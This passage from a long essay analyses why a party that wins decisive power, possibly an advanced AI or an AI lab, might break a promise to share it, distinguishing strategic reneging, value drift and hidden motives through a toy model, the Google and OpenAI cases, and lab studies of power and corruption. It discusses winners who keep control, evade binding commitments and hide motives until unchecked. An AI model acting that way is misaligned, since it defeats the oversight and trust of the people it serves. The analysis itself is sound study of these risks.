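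Suppose the sincere contender has a rival whose a will stay at 0.25. If the contender wins and shares equally, it values the result at 7.82 by its present values. If the rival wins, it keeps 80 units and gives away 20, which the contender values at 7.38. A naive contender therefore tries hard to win. A sophisticated one knows that after winning it would keep 91 units and give away 9, which it now values at 6.72. If it can't bind itself to share equally, it would rather let the rival win, even though the rival is less generous than the contender is now.

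Strotz describes two strategies for people who expect to abandon their plans. They can commit themselves beforehand, either irrevocably or with a penalty for backing out, or they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow. The second strategy doesn't help anyone else here, because a contender that expects its a to fall to 0.1 could promise 9 units instead of 50 and be fairly sure of keeping its word.

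### Rulers who are hard to classify

Suppose a winner with a = 1 comes to think that nobody else can be trusted with power. It might keep control of all 100 units and spend 50 of them on everyone else as it sees fit. Other people are no poorer than if it had kept its promise, but they don't get the say it promised them. If the winner has good reasons for its distrust, such as two earlier attempts at sharing that ended in violence, then its beliefs have changed, and it would hand over the 50 units once somebody showed it an assembly that could manage them.

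A winner's belief that only it can be trusted may be suspiciously convenient. A commenter on *Future Self Paternalism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, wanted to bind a future self whose preferences might be less moral. The commenter mainly feared that this self would knowingly do the less moral thing, but saw some chance that it would believe the less moral thing was right, because people are biased toward moral claims that suit them. A winner is especially exposed to that bias because almost no other belief would be as useful to it.

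How to classify this winner depends on how it responds to evidence. Suppose it hands over some minor powers as a trial, the trial goes well, and it finds a new reason for distrust. If this happens every time, it has probably come to want to keep power for its own sake, which is value drift. But flatterers and frightened officials might have misled a winner whose aims haven't changed. In that case, power has distorted its beliefs but not its values or incentives, so this is neither value drift nor strategic reneging. Advisers who don't depend on the winner might still be able to change its mind.

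Other winners may stop noticing other people's interests. Imagine a president who used to read letters from the public every evening, but whose staff now give her a page of cheerful statistics instead. Suppose she then sees a letter from a family that has lost its home. If she is as upset as she would once have been and acts at once, she still cares and only lacked information. If she understands the letter and feels nothing, she cares less than she did, so *a* has fallen.

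The awkward case is a president who would be upset by such a letter but never asks for one. Caring about people normally includes some wish to know how they are. If she could find out in five minutes and hasn't done so for years, she seems to have lost part of her concern. Her a may look like 1 on the rare day a letter gets past her staff, but it is closer to 0.1 for the rest of the year, when she makes most of her decisions.

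### New members, new aims

The values of a company or government can drift even if those of its members don't. Strotz imagines an estate owned by brothers, each of whom cares about all the brothers, but some more than others. The oldest living brother decides how to divide each year's income, and everyone knows that he will die within the year and the next oldest will take over. The division keeps changing because each new head favors different brothers, although no brother ever changes his mind. Strotz used the brothers to represent one person at different times, but the example fits a board of directors even better.

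A five-member board might decide by majority vote how much to keep. When it signs the promise, three members have an a of 1, one has 0.5 and one has 0.1. The middle member has an a of 1, so the board wants to share equally. Two of the most generous members then retire and are replaced by two people with an a of 0.1. The middle member now has an a of 0.1, and the board would gain 0.43 by breaking a promise that it originally needed no penalty to keep. The same could happen without new members if the board gave its least generous member sole control of the budget.

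When a board's aims change because its members do, power may or may not be the cause. A company that has won decisive power will attract people who want to use it, and it no longer needs directors whose job was to reassure regulators. If that is why the membership changed, power caused the drift through a selection effect. If the old members merely retired and their successors belong to a less generous generation, the aims changed for another reason and this isn't value drift as defined here, though people who relied on the promise are no better off.

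The founders of such a body are in a different position from the Russian, who is trying to restrain himself. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objecting that nobody in politics sets out to restrain themselves, "only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Directors who write into a company's charter a promise to defer are mostly binding successors who never agreed to it and whom they have never met.

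One response is to make agreements that expire. Forethought suggests that two great powers might first agree only on the resources they expect to use within about 20 years, partly because neither can be sure how its collective values will change. That limits the damage if the original terms were a mistake. But if one side is stronger and less generous when the agreement expires, it will negotiate the next one with that strength and those values.

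In Strotz's family, the current head can put the income into an irrevocable trust, or he can be especially generous to his favorites now because he knows they will be out of favor later. A sincere board that expects greedy successors faces the same choice. If it can't bind them, it has a reason to settle the large questions itself before it leaves, even though it promised to leave them open.

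## Hidden motives, and why a broken promise does not show its cause

An old colleague of the directors might disagree with both observers. She doubts that power changed them, and she thinks decent people would have called the assembly even with no one left to punish them. In her view, the directors had always been willing to take everything, but nobody had noticed because the directors had never had the chance.

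She is describing a hidden motive, a preference that someone had before gaining power but concealed, didn't know about, or had no occasion to act on. In the 100-unit example, the winner's a was always low, but other people, and perhaps the winner too, thought it was high. Changed incentives still matter because the old penalties kept the motive hidden. A hidden motive differs from strategic reneging in that somebody was wrong about what the winner wanted. Rivals who know that a contender is selfish can predict the betrayal.

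### Power reveals

Robert Caro, the biographer of President Lyndon Johnson, holds a version of this view. In Coutu's interview *Robert Caro*, he says that the longer he studied power, the less he believed Lord Acton's saying that it corrupts. He thinks power always reveals the leader. Once leaders no longer need anybody, we can see how they wanted to treat people and what they wanted to accomplish all along.

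Caro doesn't think the motives that power reveals are always bad. According to Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power*, Johnson blackmailed a girl into dropping out of a school election and stole a congressional race, but later steered the first civil rights legislation since the Civil War era through the Senate. If Caro is right about him, a winner could turn out to be more generous than its record suggests. But Johnson's motives are hard to separate from his incentives. As a senator from Texas, he had to please southern voters, but he hoped to become president, and for that he needed northern voters as well.

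Some people who worry about advanced AI suspect something much darker: that altruism is a mask that evolution gave people because it helps them, and that they discard it once they have enough power to do without it. One of their examples is Mao Zedong, who many people believe was a sincere idealist in his youth. The early Chinese Communist Party also appeared to want to learn about democracy and freedom from the West. Massive abuses followed once Mao and the party had power. If the mask theory is right, a contender's long record of kindness is poor evidence of what it will do after winning, because kindness was useful at the time.

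The theory seems too strong as a claim about everyone. People feel real empathy, at least for those close to them, and many refuse to do certain things because they don't want to be the kind of person who does them. There is no obvious reason for either to disappear after victory, though the part of morality that consists of following local standards to look good might. Societies would also probably be less peaceful than they are if nearly everyone would do great harm whenever they could get away with it, although a pessimist can answer that most people rarely get the chance.

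A winner could also disappoint people without ever having hidden their motives. Much of the harm that people do is a by-product of getting something they want, such as meat, or comes from not bothering to help. A winner who behaved this way might hurt few people on purpose and still do very little for them. Optimists reply that selfish wants are limited. Someone who owned a large part of a solar system could probably satisfy 99% of their selfish desires with less than 1% of it, which would leave plenty for everyone else. This argument fails if they want to rank above other people, because high rank is scarce.

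Mao's case doesn't settle whether a leader's worst motives were there all along. A review of two Mao biographies in The New York Review of Books suggests that apparently unremarkable people may become killers of millions because of peculiar circumstances or the moral numbness that absolute power brings, or they may have been evil geniuses all along "who grabbed the chance to do their worst." Falltide's *How to Steal an Army*, a blog post that draws on Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's very hostile biography, supports the last explanation. It quotes Mao as writing that other people and objects are "all there only for me," and that a good name after death could bring him no joy. If he meant that, he did little to hide his motives. But plenty of young men write such things and never hurt anyone, and biographers who know what Mao did later will notice the lines that fit it. Some of what he did also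 has a more ordinary explanation, since long-ruling dictators often purge their officers because officers can carry out coups.

### The sincere revolutionary

In the mask theory, the promiser is pretending, even if only unconsciously. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, offers an evolutionary account in which the promiser is sincere. Revolutionaries start out believing they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and end up just as corrupt without having planned it. They do this because their ancestors did the same and had more children as a result.

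The argument has roughly five steps:

1. In the small groups in which humans evolved, a man with power could use it to have more surviving children, for example by taking more wives or a larger share of the meat.
2. Nobody would support a challenger who announced that plan, and people aren't good enough liars to hide it reliably.
3. A challenger who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt, and that the whole group would be better off without him, therefore had a better chance of winning.
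4. Among the challengers who won, those who found power sweet and exploited it left more descendants than those who didn't.
5. Evolution therefore favored people who are sincere before they win and exploitative afterwards.

The challenger doesn't have to want more descendants or foresee what he will do. Yudkowsky regards the tendency as a specific biological adaptation, so he argues that a well-designed AI wouldn't have it.

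The first and fourth steps are the easiest to doubt. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be much more egalitarian than farming tribes, and the men in them stop any one man from rising far above the rest. If our ancestors lived like that, few of them had much power to exploit, and the others would have punished anyone who tried. Evolution might then have favored restraint, or at least caution. A defender could reply that small advantages add up over thousands of generations, but this would make a theory that is already close to a just-so story harder to test.

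People might also abuse power without a special adaptation for doing so. Bored animals readily learn to play annoying games with their keepers, and minor officials who never sought much power can be capricious too. A general habit of testing what they can get away with would explain both.

Whatever its origin, such a tendency would make the winner a poor judge of its own case. Yudkowsky advises that if seizing power seems righteous and altruistic to someone, they shouldn't take that as much evidence that it is. He suggests a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. The same caution would apply to directors who feel sure the world needs them to stay in charge a little longer.

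The sincere revolutionary is hard to classify, but by the definitions used here his values drift, because what he ultimately wants changes. Suppose he is one of the directors, and has had since birth a tendency to start wanting power once he holds it. In one sense nothing about him has changed. But on the day he signed, he had only the tendency, much as a person can carry the gene for a disease of middle age and be healthy at twenty. If someone had described his later conduct to him that day, he would have been horrified and would have given up a good deal to prevent it. The drift feels to him like an ordinary change of heart. A man with a hidden motive would already have wanted to dominate people, and would probably have done it in small ways, perhaps by bullying a younger brother or a junior clerk.

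Some cases will fall in between, because a desire that someone has never had occasion to act on is hard to distinguish from a disposition to acquire that desire. Either way, an honest and thorough examination of the revolutionary's values on the day he signed might find nothing wrong. Someone who knew how power generally affects people would have a better chance of predicting what he did.

### The same conduct from different histories

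In the earlier example, a contender behaves well while the penalty for breaking its word is 0.5. If we ignore honesty, any contender whose a is above about 0.06 would do the same, so good behavior rules out only the most selfish contenders. After victory the penalty falls to 0.1, and the winner keeps 80 units. An outsider who knows the utility function can work out that a is now 0.25.

The outsider still can't tell what *a* used to be. It may have been 0.25 from the start, as everyone knew, or it may have been 0.25 while everyone believed it was 1. Or it may have been 1 when the winner made the promise and fallen since. The winner acts the same way in all three histories, both before and after victory.

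EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) reports that Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Defense Department program. Google promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, then dropped those promises in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a "global competition" for AI leadership, which suggests changed incentives. But the reversal would also make sense if Google had never liked the pledge and made it to quiet its critics, or if its leaders had come to care more about national security for its own sake.

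Stigler and Becker, who treat tastes as stable, would always look for changed incentives. They also assume that tastes don't "differ importantly between people." This rules out hidden motives as an explanation, because it implies that the directors were no greedier than anyone else. If so, most people in their position would have done the same, and choosing nicer directors would achieve nothing.

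Their reason is mostly methodological. A change in tastes can explain any puzzle, so anyone who allows that explanation has no need to look further. Ruling it out forces them to keep searching for a change in prices or incomes, which other people can check. Stigler and Becker call unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has bogged down.

Heroin is the reverse of their music example. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so users who are unwilling to give up much euphoria take more heroin, yet still get less euphoria than before. Similarly, a ruler who had always wanted to feel safe and respected might need more and more control to get the same feeling. From the outside, this would look just like a growing love of control.

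This is a good rule for economists, but it isn't evidence about any particular ruler. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that no one can prove their thesis directly, and they want readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The rule works better as advice to check first whether the penalties and rewards changed. If they changed enough to explain the breach by themselves, there may be no need to suppose that the winner's values changed, though that doesn't prove the values stayed the same.

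### Evidence beyond the breach

Four other kinds of observation could help. The table gives what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| | Strategic reneging | Value drift | Hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved conduct before power | Much like its public conduct | In keeping with the promise | Worse than its public conduct |
| Conduct after losing power | Improves when penalties return | Still wants what power taught it to want | Improves when penalties return |
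| Attitude to binding beforehand | Accepts it if rivals are bound too | Seeks it if it foresees the change | Resists it, or prefers weak forms |
| Admission of the breach | Knows it is breaking its word | May no longer see why that matters | May never have taken the promise seriously |

The best evidence of a motive that someone is deliberately hiding is how they behave when unobserved, including what they write in diaries and private messages and how they treat people who can't retaliate. This evidence won't reveal a motive that the person doesn't know about, and people also use diaries to try out thoughts they never act on.

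How people behave after losing power distinguishes value drift from changed incentives and hidden motives. It does not distinguish those two from each other, because people who hid their motives before gaining power have a reason to hide them again after losing it. This evidence is never available for a holder of decisive power, because no one can take that power away. The best substitute is how the same people behaved after they gave up some smaller power, such as control of a subsidiary.

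Others can see a contender's attitude to binding while there is still time to act on it. Resistance is a bad sign, but sincere people may also resist because they want room to correct mistakes, and the sincere revolutionary might not see why anyone would need to bind him. Willingness is only somewhat reassuring, because fairly selfish contenders can want a binding promise too. In the earlier example, contenders with an a of just 0.25 each gained about 0.28 from a promise that bound them both.

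Public admissions are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a winner that knows it is breaking its word may deny it. Many actors avoid the question. When the news agency AFP asked Google about its new principles, a spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

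### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI is a better test case than Google because a lawsuit made some of a founder's private writing public. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and, by its own timeline, announced a for-profit arm with capped returns, inside the nonprofit, in March 2019. On October 28, 2025, board chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had completed a restructuring. He wrote that the nonprofit still controlled the business and now held a stake in it worth about $130 billion.

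Elon Musk, another founder, had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jurors decided only the question of timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI made such a promise or broke it.

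Incentives certainly changed. OpenAI says that in December 2018 Musk told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", and investors seldom provide that much money without expecting a return. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). With that much money at stake, people who were moderately attached to the nonprofit form could have given it up even if their attachment never changed. Someone following Stigler and Becker's advice might accept that explanation and not look for a change in values.

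Greg Brockman, Altman's co-founder, kept a private journal in 2017. The Next Web reported that he wrote in it about wanting $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie," and that the judge cited these entries when she refused to dismiss the case. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes another entry, in which Brockman writes that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him," meaning Musk, and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt." Brockman says he was considering whether to vote Musk off the board, which the founders didn't do. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and says the surrounding passages tell a very different story.

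The journal counts somewhat against value drift, at least for Brockman on this issue, because he was already thinking about a for-profit company in 2017, when OpenAI had little power to change anyone. It is weaker evidence of a hidden motive. OpenAI says that Musk also wanted a for-profit that year and created one as a proposed new structure, so the founders knew about the idea, even if the public did not. Brockman may also have wanted a for-profit mainly to pay for the research. And he worried in the journal about being morally bankrupt, so he had at least some of the dislike of dishonesty that the example above called h.

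OpenAI hasn't yet lost any significant power, so we can't learn anything from how it behaves afterward. Its board removed Altman as CEO in 2023, but he returned too quickly for anyone to see how he would behave without the job.

OpenAI's attitude to binding constraints is ambiguous. While planning its restructuring, it said that the new company's charter would require its mission to guide safety decisions, and that it was working with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI may have accepted constraints under legal pressure rather than asked for them. Twelve former employees were worried enough to submit a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes his worry easier to believe, though he had no special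 insight into what Altman or the board privately wanted.

OpenAI and Altman maintained at the trial that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Taylor presented the restructuring as a way to advance the same mission. They may well believe this, but defendants in a lawsuit have strong reason to say it either way, so the denial barely helps in choosing between the explanations. The board members' private messages to each other while they planned the restructuring would be much better evidence.

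## What laboratory experiments on power show

Seats on OpenAI's board weren't assigned at random, so we couldn't learn how the same people would have behaved without power, even from their private messages. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by giving power to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with the others. Any difference between the two groups can't be a selection effect, meaning a difference that comes from who seeks power and wins it.

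Randomly assigning people to power doesn't show whether their values changed. A student who keeps $10 when the limit is $10 and $20 when the limit is $20 may have wanted as much as she could get all along. To detect value drift, an experimenter has to measure what people want separately from what they do, or watch them choose among the same options before and after they gain power, and few experiments on power do either.

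### Making a student powerful

In the simplest method, experimenters ask some participants to spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, while others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary conversation the day before. Other experimenters tell one participant that she will be the boss of a group task and the rest that they will be her subordinates. A few give participants real control over other people's pay.

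Asking participants to recall having power, or giving them a powerful role, can reveal what the experiment is about. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, warn that participants may then behave as they think the experimenter expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, a participant who is told she is the boss may act the way she thinks bosses are supposed to act.

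In a classic 1972 experiment, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise a worker on a simulated task. He told half of them that they could use powers such as raising pay, cutting it or transferring the worker. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, recounts that these supervisors made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. The other supervisors relied on persuasion every time, but they had nothing else to use. A supervisor who can get more work by offering a raise could stop relying on persuasion without any change in values.

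Some of Kipnis's other results bear more directly on whether power changes values. The supervisors with powers gave their workers lower ratings, and only 35% of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of those without powers. They were also much less likely to think the worker was trying hard out of personal motivation. That belief may have been reasonable, since it is hard to tell whether someone who has just had a raise cares about the job or the money. If the supervisors' coldness came from that belief, power had changed what they thought of the workers rather than what they ultimately wanted.

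Kipnis's experiment had only 14 people in each group, so the difference over coffee is only six people. MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked experts in the field, but found none. In his own pilot, which covered just 28 attempts at leadership, supervisors hardly ever used their powers, and he saw no obvious difference in how the two groups rated their workers. The pilot was far too small to overturn Kipnis's result.

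### Boldness is not a value

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory, which became the leading theory in the field. According to this theory, powerful people pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically, feel better and act more freely, while people without power pay more attention to threats, think more carefully, feel worse and hold back.

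Tyler Sabey and his colleagues tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 1,712 effect sizes from earlier studies, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants. The theory held up well. Power was linked more strongly to approach than to reduced inhibition, and it appeared to affect behavior mainly through people's feelings.

A president who is cheerful, quick to see opportunities and inclined to speak before she thinks may still want exactly what she wanted as a candidate. Disinhibiting people removes whatever was keeping them from doing something they already had some wish to do. The theory therefore fits Robert Caro's view that power reveals a leader at least as well as it fits value drift. The sample of almost 270,000 people doesn't help to choose between them, because we can't tell from people's moods and actions what they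 ultimately wanted.

### Leaders who could take from their followers

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people control over real money. For their first study, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about their own pay and that of one or more followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

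By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A prosocial option took 10 points from the leader and gave each follower 20 more. An antisocial option gave the leader 50 more but took 60 in total from the followers, so the group's total fell. The researchers didn't use the words "prosocial" or "antisocial" with the leaders. They varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and by giving some leaders a fourth, very antisocial option that gave them 150 more points and took 180 from their followers.

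Giurge and colleagues later used the same design with students at another European university and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders chose an antisocial or very antisocial option. The first results column gives estimates from a statistical model, and the second gives simple shares.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
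| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but the extra followers made them more selfish only in the first, so the effect of followers is much less certain.

Leaders whose values never changed could have produced either effect. When a leader takes the antisocial option, a single follower loses 60 points, but three followers lose only 20 each. A leader might want as much money as she can get but refuse to make any one person lose more than 50 points. With the three basic options, she would choose the default if she had one follower and the antisocial option if she had three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have thought they were doing less harm to each person.

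The extra option also offered a bigger prize. Suppose a leader would feel guilt worth 80 points if she took anything at all from her followers. She would turn down a gain of 50 but accept a gain of 150, even though her guilt would be the same in both cases. Bendahan and colleagues assume instead that guilt grows in proportion to how far a leader goes beyond what people think acceptable, and that power makes each step feel less bad. If they are right, the results do suggest a change in something like h, the dislike of wrongdoing in the earlier examples. But a single choice can't show whether a leader's guilt is fixed or grows with how much she takes.

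In the data from Giurge and colleagues, about 25% of leaders given three options chose the antisocial one. With four options, 29% chose it and another 22% chose the very antisocial one. The new option therefore accounted for most of the increase in selfish choices. We would expect this if the larger prize tempted people whom the smaller one hadn't, but a weaker conscience could also have produced the same pattern.

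### What a responsible leader would do

In their second study, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants, before anyone had power, which option a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81% picked the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers announced the results to everyone and then made 168 of the 240 students leaders, each with one follower. The leaders decided on pay in fifteen rounds, divided into three stages of five.

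All the leaders began with the same three options. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third. The other 96 kept the same number of followers and the same options throughout. Leaders earned about $59 on average, and the most successful made $98, a large sum for a student in a psychology experiment.

Most leaders had said that a responsible leader wouldn't choose the antisocial option. Of those who had said so, only 19% of the leaders who then gained power never chose the antisocial or very antisocial option in the last two stages, compared with 47% of those who gained no power. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the added power, including the larger prize that came with it, led people to violate a standard they had just endorsed. But more than half of the leaders who had endorsed the standard and gained no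 power also violated it at least once, so much of the hypocrisy occurred without added power.

The timing also suggests that temptation mattered. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of behaving selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% in the first stage. It rose to 25% when they got more followers, a change that could easily have been chance, and then to 39% when the very antisocial option became available. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

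Before the experiment, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. The more honest leaders were less selfish at the start, but honesty didn't reduce the effect of power on how fast selfishness grew. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty didn't shield leaders from corruption. Honesty can still be useful in a leader, because someone who starts out less selfish and gets worse at the same rate as everyone else ends up less selfish. With only 72 leaders gaining power, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

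Bendahan and colleagues go further and say that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives once they got a taste of power." They didn't measure this change and report no second poll on what a responsible leader should do. A leader who took the money in round fifteen might have given the same answer as before, since people can break a rule they still believe in.

### Asking about values directly

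Giurge and colleagues measured moral thinking separately from conduct. They told leaders how many followers and options they would have, then tested their moral reasoning before letting them decide on pay. The test presents dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and asks which considerations matter most. People score higher the more they emphasize principles such as justice and the common good over self-interest, social approval or existing rules.

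Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower on moral outlook than leaders with one, about half a standard deviation, but they were no more selfish about pay. Leaders with an extra option were more selfish, but their scores were about the same. If a change in moral outlook had caused the selfishness, the more selfish leaders should have had lower scores.

The researchers found some signs that having more followers indirectly increased selfishness by lowering people's test scores, but this result disappeared in several versions of the analysis. It is also hard to interpret. Their scale of self-interest ranks the prosocial option above the default, so a leader who gave up money looks more selfish than one who changed nothing. A lower test score also needn't mean greed, since a leader who thought harder about the law would score lower too.

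Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, asked participants about their attitudes. They told some participants that they would be the boss of a group and would instruct, evaluate and pay subordinates. They told others that everyone would have equal control. While waiting for the task to begin, participants filled in questionnaires about how they felt at that moment, including how far they agreed with statements such as "I insist on getting the respect that is due to me."

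With 192 people, the researchers did not find that the bosses felt more entitled on average than the others. Only bosses with high testosterone felt more entitled, and the test of whether testosterone made a difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091, above the usual 0.05 threshold). These bosses were also more approving of misusing power, and that result was somewhat stronger. But the group task was a cover story and no boss ever gave an order, so the study shows at most that some people feel more entitled when they expect to be in charge.

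The experiments most likely to show a change in values are the brain-imaging studies that Tobore (2023) describes in *On power and its corrupting effects*. In these studies, power made people more bothered by getting less than others and less bothered by getting more. How much someone minds having an unfair advantage is close to *a*, the weight on other people in the earlier examples. However, the scans also suggested that power weakened self-restraint in people who were already selfish, so those people may have wanted the larger share all along. Tobore's review mostly lists ways in which power corrupts and gives little space to opposing evidence.

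In the second study by Bendahan and colleagues, power increased selfishness most in leaders with high natural levels of testosterone. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that giving men testosterone makes them more selfish. In that experiment, 500 men received a dose of testosterone and another 500 received a placebo. When the men divided $10 with someone who had no say, those given testosterone gave away only about four cents less on average, well within what chance would produce. The researchers also found no effect on trust, competitiveness or attitudes to risk.

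Earlier trials had reported such effects, but with samples of 24 to 118 people. Dreber and colleagues didn't vary power, and a single dose can't reproduce a lifetime of high testosterone, so the earlier findings about natural levels might still be right. Those findings need their own replication before anyone uses testosterone levels in saliva to screen contenders for power.

### Generosity and reputation

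*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) notes that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement, but that its effects are not always predictably negative. The evidence on generosity supports this.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effect sizes from experiments that made people feel more or less powerful and then measured helping, giving or cooperation. The average effect was close to zero in most groups of studies. It was −0.10 standard deviations in experiments that used roles or similar arrangements and −0.03 in those that used experiences such as memories, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. Self-reports and observed behavior both averaged −0.08.

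Power's effect on generosity differed greatly depending on whether others could see the behavior. Power made people more generous in public, by 0.75 standard deviations, and seemed to make them less generous in private, by 0.37, though the private result could have been chance. Power also increased generosity when the request appealed to people's own interests, but not when it appealed to altruism. Someone with steady values who wants to look good would behave this way, and so might a winner who holds an impressive assembly and then ignores its decisions.

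The exact figures may be unreliable. Only ten effect sizes concern visible behavior, and four of those may come from two experiments, since a thesis and a later paper report groups of the same sizes with the same proportions of women. Of the thirteen effect sizes for private behavior, five estimates lie outside their own margins of error, probably because some plus and minus signs are wrong.

One recent result contradicts the pattern for private behavior. In one study from *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), 150 people divided money anonymously, so giving couldn't improve their standing. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had more status gave less. The study measured how powerful people felt and didn't give them power, so generous people may simply feel more powerful.

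Experiments that manipulated power have also found good effects. In *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025), power made people more grateful, and gratitude made them more inclined to return kindness. This is more encouraging for the winner's old allies than for strangers. In *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, powerful people helped less when they lacked status, but status made no such difference among people without power. A despised winner might therefore be more dangerous than a respected one.

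If power made people stop caring what others thought, disgrace would be a poor penalty for a broken promise. Psychologists have tested whether power has this effect in three preregistered studies, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each study had between 258 and 288 participants after exclusions. In the first two, the researchers tried to make people feel more powerful by having them recall power or complete words about dominance, but neither task worked.

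The third study used a longer and more detailed memory task, which did make people feel more powerful. On a seven-point scale, people who recalled having power rated their sense of power at 4.77 on average, compared with 4.37 for those who recalled an ordinary interaction. But their concern for their reputation averaged 5.10, compared with 5.00, a difference that chance could easily explain. This counts against the idea that merely feeling powerful makes people indifferent to their reputation. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of actually having power, because someone who remembers captaining a school team can still lose friends by behaving badly.

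Other researchers have also struggled to reproduce the effects of recalling power. Two earlier experiments found that it improved people's golf and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tried golf, tracing and word-search tasks with much larger samples. Across 603 people, the effect on motor skill was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. In their first golf experiment, people who wrote about having power didn't report feeling significantly more in charge of the situation they described than people who wrote about an ordinary interaction.

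The failed golf experiment doesn't refute a study of greed, and putting has little to do with keeping promises, but many of the best-known findings about power depend on the same memory task. When that task doesn't reliably make people feel powerful, a null result may mean only that the participants didn't feel powerful, and a positive result may partly reflect demand effects, in which participants act as they think the experimenter expects. The experiments that gave people real control over pay deserve more weight, even though there are far fewer of them.

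### Power as an amplifier

Power seems to make some people kinder and others crueler. Sabey thinks this is because it strengthens whatever tendencies people already have. "Power is like caffeine," he says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). The studies he and his colleagues reviewed link power to helping people and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

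A 2001 experiment that MacLellan summarizes supports him. The experimenters chose some students who tended to think about what they owed others and some who tended to think about what they would get in return, and let them divide work between themselves and absent partners. The first group took more of the work, while the second left more of it to their partners.

The results from Bendahan and colleagues fit less well with the idea that power amplifies character. If it did, power should have widened the gap between honest and dishonest leaders, but honesty made no detectable difference to the effect of power. The researchers also did not find that power had a larger effect on people who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game.

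The effect of amplification on a person with mixed motives is also unclear, because it could make them break promises without making them more selfish. Suppose power doubled how much the winner in the 100-unit example cared about both what it keeps and what others get. Its favorite division would still be 80 units for itself and 20 for everyone else, and a would still be 0.25, because the two motives would have grown equally. But its gain from breaking the promise would double from 0.24 to 0.48. If the penalty stayed at 0.3, a winner that used to keep its word would now break it, because it would care more about the result than about the punishment.

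The theory is easy to apply after the fact, because if a new director becomes a bully, one can always say he had the tendency all along. Testing it requires measuring people's traits before they gain power, as the 2001 experimenters did. Even a careful test could miss a motive that someone has never had occasion to act on, since it may not show up in a questionnaire.

People's beliefs about what their power is for may also matter. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, ran an email role-play in which some participants made all the decisions and others depended on them. The powerful participants were better than the powerless ones at distinguishing between the people they dealt with, but this advantage could shrink when their task directed their responsibility toward the organization. This suggests that a winner who feels responsible for "humanity" might pay less attention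 to individual people than one who feels responsible for those individuals.

### An hour in charge

Value drift, as defined here, has to last. The leaders in the study by Bendahan and colleagues used their power for fifteen rounds and then collected their pay, but nobody checked a month later whether they had become greedier.

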